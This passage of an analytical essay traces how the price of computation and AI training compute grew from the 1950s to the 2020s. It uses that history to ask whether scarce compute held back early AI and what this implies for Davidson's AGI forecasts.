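The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected data on 253 ways of computing, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. He measured their speed relative to that of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80.

No single test suits all these devices, so Nordhaus linked several. For mechanical calculators, he used how long an addition took. For computers up to about 1975, he used a formula combining calculating speed, memory, word length and the time spent reading and printing data. For later computers, he used standard sets of test programs. Errors could build up across these links, so he checked the result by timing a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell personal computer. The Dell was 470 billion times as fast as a person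 by this test, compared with 410 billion by his linked index.

To find the cost of a computation, Nordhaus charged 10% of a machine's price each year for interest and 10% for depreciation, assumed 2,000 hours of use, and added running costs. We can try this on the IBM 704, a computer that several early AI researchers used. It cost about $2 million, so interest and depreciation came to $400,000 a year, or 5.6 cents for each second of use. It could do about 12,000 floating-point additions a second, and

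12,000 / 0.056 ≈ 216,000 FLOP per dollar

before running costs. Davidson begins his count of compute trials with $1 of computing in 1956, which on his figures bought about 650,000 FLOP. An owner who ran a 704 for three shifts a day instead of one would have got almost exactly that.

Most computers of the 1950s were much worse value. On the median machine in Nordhaus's data, a million computations, as he defines them, cost 76 cents in 2006 money. He counts one FLOP as roughly 475 computations, so a 1956 dollar bought only about 16,000 FLOP on that machine. His table prints the price as $76, but the growth rates he calculates from it fit only 76 cents. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* found a larger discrepancy in a 2001 version of his work, where the price scale on one chart differs from Moravec's by about seven orders of magnitude. Mistakes like these change the price level but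 not how fast prices fell.

The table gives Nordhaus's estimates of the fall after inflation.

| Period | Time for the price to halve | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years | 70-fold |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years | 38-fold |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years | 9-fold |
| 1985–1995 | 11 months | 1,700-fold |
| 1995–2006 | 14 months | 800-fold |

Nordhaus could not determine the cause or exact timing of the slowdown in the middle. These rates imply a fall of about 110,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, close to the 100,000-fold growth in general computer power that Moravec reported. Nordhaus used some of Moravec's estimates and methods, so the two figures are not independent.

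At these rates, the price of computation fell by just over 10 orders of magnitude from 1956 to 2006, or by 11 at the simpler rates Nordhaus gives for the periods before and after 1980. If the price then halved every two and a half years, roughly as it did for graphics processors, the total fall by 2020 is between 12 and 13 orders of magnitude, or between 11 and 12 without correcting for inflation. The 11 orders of magnitude that Davidson assumes therefore look about right, and the 13.5 in one of his footnotes looks too high.

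Official statistics show a much slower fall. US government price indexes for computers dropped by about 20% a year relative to other prices between 1969 and 2004, or three orders of magnitude in total, while Nordhaus's rate for that period gives almost eight. The indexes are a poor guide to the price of a FLOP because the government tracked the prices of a computer's components, and much of what people spend goes on disks, software and other things that do no calculation.

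### The machines AI groups used

Cheaper computing helps a researcher only if the savings go into a more powerful machine. The table gives approximate figures for computers that AI groups used.

| Machine | First year | Speed in MIPS | Price | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JOHNNIAC | 1953 | 0.015 | Not for sale | Staff of the RAND Corporation |
| IBM 704 | 1955 | 0.04 | $2 million | Several institutions, in shifts |
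| PDP-6 | 1964 | 0.25 | $300,000 | A laboratory |
| PDP-10 | 1967 | Just under 1 | $1 million | A laboratory |
| Symbolics 3600 | 1983 | About 1 | $100,000 | One person |
| Sparc-2 | 1990 | 20 | $15,000 | One person |

In 1956 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon ran the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic, on the JOHNNIAC computer at RAND, a research organisation in California. The JOHNNIAC performed 15,000 operations a second, so a 15-minute search for a proof used 13.5 million operations. A graphics card of the 2020s performs that many operations in less than a millionth of a second.

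John McCarthy began developing Lisp, for decades the main programming language of AI, on the IBM 704 at MIT. MIT used the machine for one shift, other New England colleges for another and IBM for a third. Moravec credits the 704 with "a good fraction of a MIPS", but it executed about 40,000 instructions a second. The plateau he describes at 1 MIPS therefore began after 1960, and AI researchers' machines became about 25 times as fast between the 704 and the PDP-10.

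Individual researchers got less of that gain, because laboratories adopted time-sharing, in which a computer switches rapidly between many people's programs. If thirty people ran programs at once on a PDP-10, each got about 30,000 instructions a second, fewer than someone using a 704 alone. A researcher who worked at night could get much more. In the late 1970s, the manufacturer also gave the Stanford laboratory a faster model, rated at 1.5 MIPS, to thank it for helping with the design.

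Lisp machines reversed this change in the 1980s. They were single-user computers with hardware designed to run Lisp programs quickly, and one of the best known was the Symbolics 3600. Moravec's figures show no progress in these years because a Lisp machine was about as fast as a PDP-10. But a researcher who had been getting a thirtieth of a PDP-10 on a busy afternoon had about thirty times as much computing power with a Lisp machine.

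The total computing power available to the field also grew. A dozen laboratories with one PDP-10 each had about 12 MIPS in total. Manufacturers sold several thousand Lisp machines during the 1980s, which together provided several thousand MIPS, not counting other workstations. Total compute may therefore have grown several hundredfold while the power available to a single program hardly changed.

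### Supercomputers and the Connection Machine

Larger computers existed throughout this period, but AI groups could not afford them. Moravec told Hanson that the few million dollars these groups spent on computers over decades would not have bought one serious supercomputer or paid for its upkeep.

Few supercomputers were available. Most went to nuclear weapons laboratories or to the National Security Agency for codebreaking, and even the national weather service used cheaper machines. Chess programmers got time on Cray and Control Data supercomputers because the makers were testing the machines before delivering them to the weapons laboratories.

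Supercomputers were also expensive for the work they did. Nordhaus compared IBM's Blue Horizon, which had a list price of $50 million in 2002, with a 2004 Dell personal computer. The supercomputer cost about 34 times as much for the same amount of computation.

In 1974, Moravec thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could link a million microprocessors into a machine as powerful as a brain within ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade, he no longer expected anyone to pay for it. Robotics groups tried to build cheap specialised supercomputers for vision, but getting the hardware and compilers to work well usually took about five years, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less.

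The Connection Machine was an especially large effort of this kind. Its second version, the CM-2, linked thousands of tiny processors in a grid, and several AI laboratories received one with 4,096 processors. Such a machine could theoretically do almost 2 billion FLOP/s. Moravec spent a sabbatical at its maker, Thinking Machines, in 1992 and tried to adapt a program that combined a robot's sensor readings into a map of its surroundings.

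The readings and the map formed two separate grids, and the program had to keep aligning them, which required slow transfers of data between distant processors. Moravec tried half a dozen arrangements and never got more than about 40 MIPS. The Sparc-2 on his desk gave him 20 MIPS, so two of them would have matched that speed for less money and with much easier programming. By his account, other users had the same experience, and the machines in AI laboratories saw little use.

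The CM-2's advertised speed was more than forty times what Moravec got from it, though a program better suited to its grid of processors would have come closer. Estimates of past compute based on lists of equipment can therefore overstate how much computation researchers actually got.

Concentrating the field's ordinary computers at a few sites was no easier. Moravec estimated that giving the machines of 99% of AI sites to the other 1% would have equaled seven years of hardware progress, but he expected the political reaction to cut AI funding by 90%.

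By the 1990s, researchers could run programs on their colleagues' computers. Moravec ran learning programs on a few dozen networked workstations for weeks at a time over holidays, when slowing the machines down didn't bother anyone. Researchers later used dedicated clusters. Around 2003, Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal spent about three weeks training a neural language model on 40 processors.

### Estimating the compute of one system

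These machines limited how much computation a program could use, but most programs used far less than their laboratory had. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the training compute of 123 systems published since 1952. To be included, a system had to learn from data, have published experimental results and improve on earlier work. It also had to be notable, for example because it had more than 1,000 citations or was historically important.

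Papers rarely state how much compute a system used, so Sevilla and colleagues estimated it with two methods from OpenAI's earlier survey, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. The first is to count the arithmetic operations for one training example and multiply by the number of examples. The second is to multiply the training time by the speed of the hardware. OpenAI counted each addition and each multiplication as one operation, regardless of numerical precision.

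NETtalk, a neural network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in 1987, shows how the first method works. It learned to pronounce English text by looking at seven letters at a time and choosing a sound for the middle one. It had 203 inputs, 80 units in a middle layer and 26 outputs, with 18,629 adjustable numbers in all. Each of these takes about six FLOP per training example: one multiplication and one addition to produce the output, and about twice as much work to correct the network afterwards. Fifty passes through a text of about 5,000 letters make 250,000 examples, so training took

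18,629 × 6 × 250,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10^10 FLOP

Epoch AI, which now maintains the list of systems, gives the same figure. Training would have taken 39 hours at about 200,000 FLOP/s, a realistic speed for a VAX.

The estimate assumes that the program did all of this arithmetic. Only seven of NETtalk's 203 inputs were on at a time, one for each letter, and the rest were zero. A program that skipped the zeros would have used 2,640 connections per letter instead of 18,320. The true figure could therefore be about one-seventh of the estimate, and the only way to check is to read the code.

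Arthur Samuel's checkers program illustrates the second method. Samuel reported in 1959 that after eight to ten hours on an IBM 704, the program had learned to play better than he did. Ten hours at 12,000 FLOP/s is 4.3 × 10^8 FLOP, which again matches Epoch AI's figure. But a checkers program spends most of its time generating and comparing moves and does little floating-point arithmetic, so the estimate is a measure of machine time in units of FLOP.

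### Three eras of training compute

Sevilla and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each system's compute against its publication date, fitted straight lines, and divided the history into three eras.

| Era | Systems | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21 months |
| Deep learning, 2010–2022 | 72 | 6 months |
| Large-scale systems, from late 2015 | 16 | 10 months |

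The first trend is close to Moore's law. The third overlaps with the second in time and covers the systems of large companies, which used about a hundred times as much compute as other systems of the time.

The first line is fitted to only 19 systems over 58 years. To test how much the slope depended on these data, Sevilla and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from them and multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between one half and two. The doubling time was between 17 and 29 months in 95% of these trials. Over 58 years, that range gives 24 to 41 doublings, with a central estimate of 33.

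Epoch AI has since expanded the list to more than 3,500 models. The list now has compute estimates for about sixty systems from before 2010, three times as many as in 2022. The table shows some of the systems that set records.

| Year | System | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Perceptron, an early neural network | 6.9 × 10^5 |
| 1960 | Perceptron, later experiments | 7.2 × 10^8 |
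| 1987 | NETtalk | 2.8 × 10^10 |
| 1989 | Network for reading postal codes | 1.5 × 10^12 |
| 1992 | TD-Gammon, a backgammon program | 1.8 × 10^13 |
| 1997 | LSTM | 3.2 × 10^13 |
| 2000 | Neural language model | 6.3 × 10^15 |
| 2007 | Google language model | 1.4 × 10^18 |

These records grew unevenly. None of the ten systems with estimates between mid-1960 and the end of 1986 used as much compute as the perceptron experiments of 1960. The 1986 paper that made back-propagation, the standard way of training neural networks, widely known comes close, with 6.7 × 10^8 FLOP. All 31 doublings between 1960 and 2007 therefore came in the last two decades or so. The long plateau resembles Moravec's thirty years at 1 MIPS, but it happened because few AI researchers were training anything large, not because of the machines. Even at three instructions per FLOP, a PDP-10 running for a year could have done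 more than ten thousand times the arithmetic of the perceptron experiments.

The last row has the largest effect on how much computation AI research appears to have had. Sevilla and colleagues' trend reaches 2 × 10^14 FLOP in 2010, but the Google model used 7,000 times as much in 2007, about three times as much as AlexNet used in 2012. Epoch AI's figure for the Google model is what 1,500 computers would perform in a day at about 10^10 FLOP/s each. The program mostly counted how often short phrases occurred, which needs little floating-point arithmetic, so whether it belongs in the table depends on whether we want to measure arithmetic or the use of computers. Without it, the record in 2007 is still the 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP from 2000, about eight doublings lower.

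### What the estimates leave out

Epoch AI labels its estimates by how wrong they might be. It considers the best accurate to within a factor of three, the next group to within a factor of ten, and the most speculative to within a factor of thirty. A factor of thirty is about five doublings, and some of the other gaps are larger.

Most AI programs before the 1990s had no training run. They searched through possibilities using rules that people had written, so a list of training compute omits them. Deep Blue appears in Epoch AI's list with its compute left blank. Moravec rated it at 3 million MIPS for chess, and it had about two hours to think in a full-length game:

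3 × 10^12 instructions per second × 7,200 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^16 instructions

In 1996 the theorem-proving program EQP settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer, which comes to 1.5 × 10^14 instructions.

Comparing these programs with neural networks requires converting between instructions and FLOP. In Nordhaus's units, a 1 MIPS computer does about 150 million computations a second and a FLOP counts as 475 computations, so a FLOP equals about three instructions. At that rate, EQP used more compute than the LSTM of 1997, and one game by Deep Blue used over 200 times as much. The rate is rough, because a computer without floating-point hardware might need dozens of instructions to multiply two fractional numbers.

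For Deep Blue, the larger uncertainty is whether to count its chess chips. Moravec put the machine's general-purpose power at only 1,000 MIPS, because those chips could only be used for chess. Using that figure instead of 3 million MIPS changes the result by a factor of 3,000, or almost twelve doublings.

The list also favours systems that people still remember. It includes small experiments that introduced famous ideas, but would probably leave out a failed project from 1975 that used a lot of computation. Because a record is the highest value in a list, a missing system can only make it too low. Older failures are the hardest to find, so the record for the 1960s and 1970s is more likely to be too low than the record for the 2000s, which would make the growth look faster than it was.

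Moravec's holiday experiments are probably an example of large computations that the list omits. Thirty workstations at 20 MIPS each, running for two weeks, execute about 7 × 10^14 instructions, equivalent to 2 × 10^14 FLOP. That is more than ten times the compute of TD-Gammon.

Finally, Sevilla and colleagues counted only the last training run of each system. Sejnowski and Rosenberg tried networks of several sizes, and most researchers discard many attempts before publishing one. If researchers always used about ten times as much compute in total as in the final run, leaving out the earlier runs would not affect the estimated growth rate, but nobody knows whether the ratio stayed constant.

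### How many doublings are in doubt

Many of these errors don't affect a count of doublings, which depends only on the first and last values. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and that figure is fairly certain, so almost all the doubt is about the first value. Davidson's $1 of computing in 1956 happens to be nearly the same amount as Epoch AI's figure for the 1957 perceptron, and both give 59 doublings up to 2020.

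Other starting points are reasonable. There are 49 doublings counting from the perceptron experiments of 1960, and 73 counting from Theseus, a mechanical mouse that learned its way through a maze in 1950 with the equivalent of about 40 FLOP. The starting value is uncertain by about seven orders of magnitude. Davidson's exchange-rate method gives a 10.2% chance of AGI by 2036 with 49 past doublings and 8.8% with 73, compared with his estimate of 9.5%. The expected number of doublings to reach AGI under that method is about 91, so a dozen more or fewer past doublings without AGI make little difference.

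The timing of the doublings is much less certain. The table compares four measures for 1960 to 1986, a period of slow AI progress that Moravec blamed on weak computers.

| Measure | Doublings, 1960–1986 |
|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues' trend line | 15 |
| Price of a computation, from Nordhaus | 12 |
| Speed of a typical AI researcher's machine | Fewer than 5 |
| Largest training run in Epoch AI's list | 0 |

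Most AI programs of that time did not learn from data, so machine speed is the best guide to how much compute they could use. By that measure, the compute available to AI researchers doubled less than half as many times as falling prices would have allowed.

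## Whether scarce computation held AI back before deep learning

Moravec blamed AI's slow progress before 1990 on a shortage of computing power. Whether he was right depends on what researchers would have done with faster machines. If they also lacked the right methods, they would have produced the same disappointing programs sooner.

### What researchers said at the time

The founders of AI mostly thought that computers were good enough and programs were not. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described a game in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, and called the problem "mainly one of programming". He would have been surprised if the machine needed more than 10^9 binary digits of storage, or about 125 megabytes. He thought it probably needed no extra speed, because the parts of a computer already worked about a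 thousand times faster than nerve cells. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people could write the whole program in fifty years:

1,000 × 60 × 50 × 365 ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

Turing's argument about speed compares one computer component with one nerve cell, but a brain has about 100 billion neurons working at once. A computer of 1950 carried out one instruction at a time, roughly a thousand a second. By Moravec's later estimate of the brain's speed, that was eleven orders of magnitude too slow to match it. Turing's figure for storage is easier to test. According to Moravec, larger computers had several billion bits by 1995, and no program could play the imitation game well. Either Turing had underestimated the storage needed, or storage was not the main obstacle.

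Turing also proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, as a quicker method than writing the program by hand. He didn't expect the first attempt to succeed, so researchers would have to teach one machine, see how well it learned, and try another. He assumed teaching each machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. At that pace a researcher could finish only a few attempts in a career, so the plan gave researchers a reason to want faster machines, though Turing didn't mention it.

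In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) agreed with Turing about programming. They granted that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

By the 1970s there was a stronger argument that faster computers would not help. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside AI, to assess the field while researchers in Edinburgh were pressing for a PDP-10 computer. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) blamed much of the field's disappointment on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in possible combinations as a problem gets larger. In theorem proving, Lighthill wrote, it was "rapidly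 cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". If a program tries all ten choices at each step of a proof, a proof of n steps requires up to 10^n attempts, so a computer a thousand times as fast can find proofs only three steps longer in the same time.

Lighthill thought weak computers were only part of the reason for AI's slow progress. He acknowledged that they had helped to limit robots to handling coloured blocks on table-tops, and that programs needed discouraging amounts of computer time to tell everyday objects apart. But his report was so damaging that British AI took almost a decade to recover. The belief that more computing power won't help can leave researchers with little of it. Moravec told Hanson that American AI had a milder version of this problem, because McCarthy and others taught generations of students that they didn't need more power.

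McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. The Dartmouth proposal supports him, since it describes trying every answer in order as inefficient. He thought the field most needed better ways to represent knowledge in a program. He predicted that better search alone would not produce master-level chess, because a program would also have to recognise the patterns that people call chess ideas.

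This prediction was wrong. In 1983 Belle, a Bell Labs machine with special chess circuits, reached master level by searching every line of play about eight half-moves deep. Because of the combinatorial explosion, Belle could search only a few half-moves deeper than earlier programs, but this made it a much stronger player.

In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), McCarthy still thought that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that when a computer needs a lot of computation to match people, its programmers must lack understanding. This makes his view hard to refute, because he could treat any success of brute force as a sign of missing ideas. A better test is to run a program written decades later on an old computer and see how well it performs.

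### Modern chess programs at 1990s speeds

*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) estimates how well Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs that used conventional search, would have played on older computers. Hippke simulated slower hardware by limiting how many positions the program could examine, and ran 10,000 matches in which it played slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. He then used published benchmarks to convert positions roughly into millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 at 68 MIPS, and an Intel 486 processor sold in 1994 provided 70.

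With a better program, Stockfish, an ordinary desktop computer could have matched the world champion in 1994, three years before Deep Blue did. Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess, about 44,000 times the desktop's speed. Hippke estimates that Stockfish needs 100 to 1,000 times less computation than ordinary chess programs of the period, a gain equal to about ten years of hardware progress. The advantage shrinks on the slower computers of the 1980s, where no program can examine enough positions to play well. Hippke gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which almost no computer had in 1994, but thinks this shifts the result by less than a year.

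The reverse experiment is to run an old program on a new computer. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021), Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games to a modern Stockfish on the same machine. The gap was too large to measure from these games, so Hippke compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computation to match the newer one, while affordable processors had become only eight times as fast. Faster hardware explained 30% to 50% of the improvement over those years, and better programming explained the rest. Hippke tested only fast games, so the split may differ in slower ones.

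These results suggest that chess programmers of the 1990s lacked ideas as well as speed. But Stockfish's developers found many of their improvements through trial and error. Since 2013, they have used volunteers' computers to test each proposed change over thousands of games. By the time Stockfish 8 appeared in 2016, these tests had used hundreds of years of processor time. A 486 is several hundred times slower than the processors they ran on, so it would have needed tens of thousands of years to do the same tests. Programmers in 1994 had a machine that could run Stockfish, but they had far less computing power than was used to develop it.

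### A 1989 network with 33 years of hindsight

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had 9,760 adjustable numbers, learned from 7,291 small grayscale images, and took three days to train on a Sun workstation. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy repeated this work in *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now* (2022), training the network in about 90 seconds on his laptop.

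The original images no longer exist, so Karpathy shrank digits from MNIST, a later collection, to the same size. He then added modern techniques one at a time and counted mistakes on 2,007 test images. The last column below gives the number of days each training run would have taken on the 1989 workstation, calculated from the number of images it processed.

| Version | Test error | Mistakes | Days on the 1989 workstation |
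|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 4.09% | 82 | 3 |
| With a modern loss function | 4.38% | 87 | 3 |
| Also with a modern optimiser | 3.59% | 72 | 3 |
| Also with images shifted by up to a pixel | 2.19% | 43 | 8 |
| Also with dropout and simpler units | 1.59% | 32 | 10 |
| Original method, 50,000 images | 2.74% | 54 | 89 |

The optimiser adjusts the network after each error. Dropout switches off random units during training, which discourages the network from memorising its examples. Together, the modern techniques cut mistakes by about 60% without a larger network or any newly collected data. They more than tripled the training time, to ten days, but that was still possible in 1989.

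More data helped too, and combining it with the modern techniques cut the error to 1.25%. However, training on 50,000 images for as long as Karpathy did would have taken the workstation three months. After these changes, Karpathy was running out of ideas that helped, and he thought further gains would have required a bigger computer, though he didn't test a larger network. Many other inventions of those 33 years mainly help in training much larger networks, so researchers in 1989 would have had little use for them.

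LeCun's network also provides a test of Lighthill's claim that the recognition of handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach". The Sun workstation ran at about 10 MIPS, so a PDP-10 would have needed about a month to train the same network. The computers of 1973 were therefore fast enough, at least for digits. Researchers lacked a collection of digitised examples and a practical way to train a network with several layers. Paul Werbos suggested using back-propagation for that purpose in his 1974 thesis, but few people took it up until 1986.

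A month of uninterrupted time was hard to get on a computer that a whole laboratory shared. If thirty users had split the time equally, a month-long job would have taken two and a half years. Even in 1989, one workstation could complete only about 120 three-day runs in a year, while Karpathy's laptop could complete the same number in three hours.

### A transformer on a PDP-11

A programmer called Damien went further back in *ATTN/11* (dbrll, 2026), training a tiny transformer on a PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer. The network has one layer and 1,216 parameters, and it learns to reverse a sequence of eight digits. As Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) points out, reversing a list is trivial for an ordinary program. It is harder for a network, which has to learn where to send each digit from its position alone.

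Damien's first version, in Fortran, would have taken about six and a half hours to train. He cut this to two and a half hours by choosing a different learning rate for each part of the network. He then rewrote the program in assembly language, using whole-number arithmetic and replacing slow calculations with tables. This cut training to five and a half minutes, making it about 70 times as fast as the first version on the same computer. He had modern help, as he tested the arithmetic in his own modern programming system and used AI tools as assistants.

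The experiment shows that a 1970s computer could train a transformer, but it doesn't make a lack of ideas the likely reason nobody did. The program did about 60,000 useful arithmetic operations a second. At that speed, training the larger of the two translation models in Google's 2017 transformer paper would take about 12 million years. A researcher who thought of the design in 1976 could have shown only that it reversed short lists. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over earlier networks grows with scale, so small tests would have given little reason to pursue it.

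### Old methods on graphics processors

Running an old method on much faster hardware tests the opposite possibility, that the ideas were ready before the computers were. Graphics processors, designed for video games, made such tests possible in the late 2000s. They suit neural networks because training repeats the same multiplications and additions many times.

Raina, Madhavan and Ng wrote in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009) that slow training was forcing researchers to use smaller models or fewer examples. They trained deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data, up to 70 times faster on a graphics processor than on an ordinary dual-core processor. For a network with 100 million parameters, they cut the training time from several weeks to about a day. The faster training let a researcher try in a month what would otherwise have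 taken years, although it did not make the networks more accurate.

In 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland used this speed to train a much larger neural network than usual, with 12 million weights. It was the plainest kind, with fully connected layers, and they trained it with the back-propagation of the 1980s. It misread 0.35% of the MNIST test digits, about half the error rate of the best earlier network of this kind and slightly lower than that of any other method. Training took nearly five days on a graphics card. They estimated that the card was about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, on which the same run would have taken six months.

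This is the clearest case of compute holding back an existing idea, though it doesn't isolate the effect of hardware, because Cireşan and colleagues also stretched and rotated the training images to produce new examples. Others had already used that technique on smaller networks. Digit recognition was also nearly solved by then, so halving the error rate changed little in practice.

AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, was a much larger advance. Its top five guesses missed the right label for 16% of the pictures, compared with 26% for its closest rival. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained it at the University of Toronto for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming graphics cards that sold for roughly $500 each. The network was too large for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one card, so they split it across both. The workstation that trained LeCun's network would have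 needed more than 2,000 years to train AlexNet.

Krizhevsky and colleagues also measured the effects of some of these choices. A network with half as many filters per layer, small enough for one card, had an error rate 1.2 percentage points higher. In a separate test, replacing the traditional units with simpler ones made a network learn six times as fast, a gain equivalent to two or three doublings of hardware speed. The 2012 result therefore needed graphics cards, newer techniques and ImageNet's labelled pictures.

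Large amounts of computation were already available to anyone who could pay. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 of Google's machines for three days. A year later, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* reported training networks of that size in a couple of days on three machines with graphics processors. Graphics processors made such experiments cheap enough for a university group, which may have mattered more than any increase in the largest amount of compute used. AlexNet convinced the field to adopt deep learning, but it adds nothing to Davidson's count of trials if Google's 2007 language model counts as the compute record.

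### The hardware lottery

Hooker named this dependence on other people's machines in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Deep neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost for decades. Researchers had back-propagation and convolutional networks by 1989, but ordinary processors ran them poorly. AI laboratories were buying Lisp machines, which were good at manipulating symbols. The hardware that neural networks needed was developed for video games.

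Hooker's argument is about the kind of computer as well as the amount of computing. In chess, for example, Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which learned in much the same way as AlphaZero, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish to reach the same level on an ordinary 1990s processor. The learned approach would have looked worse then, although it outplays conventional search on suitable hardware.

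The hardware lottery can also delay ideas today. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an alternative to convolutional networks that Hinton has promoted, whose operations run slowly on current chips. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would outperform convolutional networks on hardware designed for them. The same uncertainty affects every claim that hardware held back an unsuccessful method, because the method may simply be worse. The claim is convincing for neural networks only because their results improved once suitable hardware arrived.

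### Compute, ideas or experiments

If compute was the main constraint on AI before 2010, old methods should improve greatly on new computers, and new methods should achieve little on old ones. If ideas were the main constraint, we would expect the opposite. Some experiments support each view. Cireşan's network and Belle improved on earlier results mainly through faster hardware, which suggests that compute was the constraint. But Stockfish plays at Kasparov's level on a 486, and modern techniques remove most of the errors of a network from 1989, which suggests that ideas were.

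Even in robotics, where Moravec thought computing power mattered most, one good idea could match many years of hardware progress. Three-dimensional maps of a robot's surroundings had seemed out of reach for years until 1992, when Moravec's group found ways to build them with a hundredth of the computation, a gain equal to nearly seven doublings of computing power.

A third possibility is that compute mattered because researchers need experiments to find good ideas. If so, old computers should have been able to run a finished method but not the experiments needed to discover it. Chess fits this explanation, since nobody in 1994 had the computation used to tune Stockfish. Digit recognition fits it too. A PDP-10 could have trained LeCun's network once, but hardly the dozens of failed versions that would probably have come before it. Dropout and AlexNet's simpler units also came into wide use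 between 2010 and 2012, just as graphics cards made experiments faster.

Scarce compute is a weaker explanation for the history of back-propagation, because Werbos worked it out with very little computation. Other researchers had no strong reason to adopt it until someone could demonstrate that it worked. So a shortage of compute may have delayed the recognition of good ideas more than their invention. It can't explain all of the delay, though, since the demonstrations that persuaded people in 1986 were small enough to run on a computer from the early 1970s.

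The time between the first suitable computer and the first success shrank across these three cases. It was at least 16 years for handwritten digits (from Lighthill's report to LeCun's network), about ten for chess, and about two for AlexNet (the GTX 580 went on sale in late 2010). We would not expect this if ideas arrived at a steady pace regardless of the computers available. Cheaper experiments could explain the change, but three cases from different problems are weak evidence, and far more people were working on AI by 2012.

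Hanson concluded that if only hardware matters, and any number of researchers could work together without getting in each other's way, the best plan in 1998 would have been to stop AI research and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough. That plan would fail if each discovery depends on the results of earlier experiments, because experiments take time however many people there are. The evidence best fits the view that compute limited both the size of networks and the experiments that improved them, particularly from the late 1980s onwards. In the 1960s and 1970s, missing ideas and data probably mattered as much as compute.

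### What the failures before 2010 are evidence of

A failed attempt to build AGI is evidence about how hard AGI is only if the attempt could have succeeded. At about 300,000 FLOP/s, a PDP-10 would have taken some 30 billion years to train GPT-3, more than twice the age of the universe. Nobody in 1970 could have built AGI with the methods of the 2020s, however good their ideas, so the failures of that time provide almost no evidence about how much further those methods have to go.

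Researchers' decades of failure to find the right program count against McCarthy's view that it would have run on the computers of the 1970s, because they were using machines he considered fast enough. A forecaster who agrees with him should treat those decades as real failures but measure them in years of research, because on his view researchers had enough compute. A forecaster who agrees with Moravec should mostly ignore those decades and start counting later.

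The choice makes a moderate difference to the forecast. Davidson's exchange-rate method counts 59 failed doublings of compute up to 2020. If Google's 2007 language model held the record in 2010, 41 of those doublings came earlier. Leaving them out, and keeping his other assumptions, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is

11/(91 + 18 + 11) ≈ 9%

21/(91 + 18 + 21) ≈ 16%

for $100 million and $100 billion of spending. The average is about 13%, compared with 9.5% when every doubling since 1956 counts. Someone who gives the earlier doublings half weight, because some of them might have been enough with better ideas, gets 11%.

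## Whether each doubling of computation brings equal progress

Counting compute in doublings treats the step from 10^10 to 2 × 10^10 FLOP as equally likely to produce AGI as the step from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The later step adds 10^15 times as much computation. Giving later doublings slightly more or less weight can change the forecast more than moving the start date does.

### Equal amounts or equal percentages

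Suppose instead that each trial is a fixed amount of computation, say 10^18 FLOP added to the record, and the record now stands at 10^26. That makes 100 million trials so far. Google's 2007 language model brought the count to about one, and GPT-3 brought it to 300,000 in 2020. On this assumption, more than 99% of all trials have happened since 2020, so the failures of the twentieth century are almost no evidence about AGI.

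The formula m/(b + n + m) also works with FLOP as the unit. In Davidson's $100 million case, the record rises from 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to about 6.5 × 10^26 in 2036. The table shows how the chance of AGI by 2036 depends on the amount of compute initially thought to give even odds of reaching it.

| Compute that gives even odds | Trials of equal amounts | Trials of equal percentages |
|---|---|---|
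| 10^24 FLOP | 99.8% | 8.5% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 87% | 8.1% |
| 10^28 FLOP | 6.1% | 7.7% |
| 10^30 FLOP | 0.06% | 7.4% |

If each equal amount of added compute brings equal progress, the forecast is nearly certain one way or the other unless the compute needed for even odds of AGI is close to the 2036 record. Davidson uses percentage steps to avoid this false precision.

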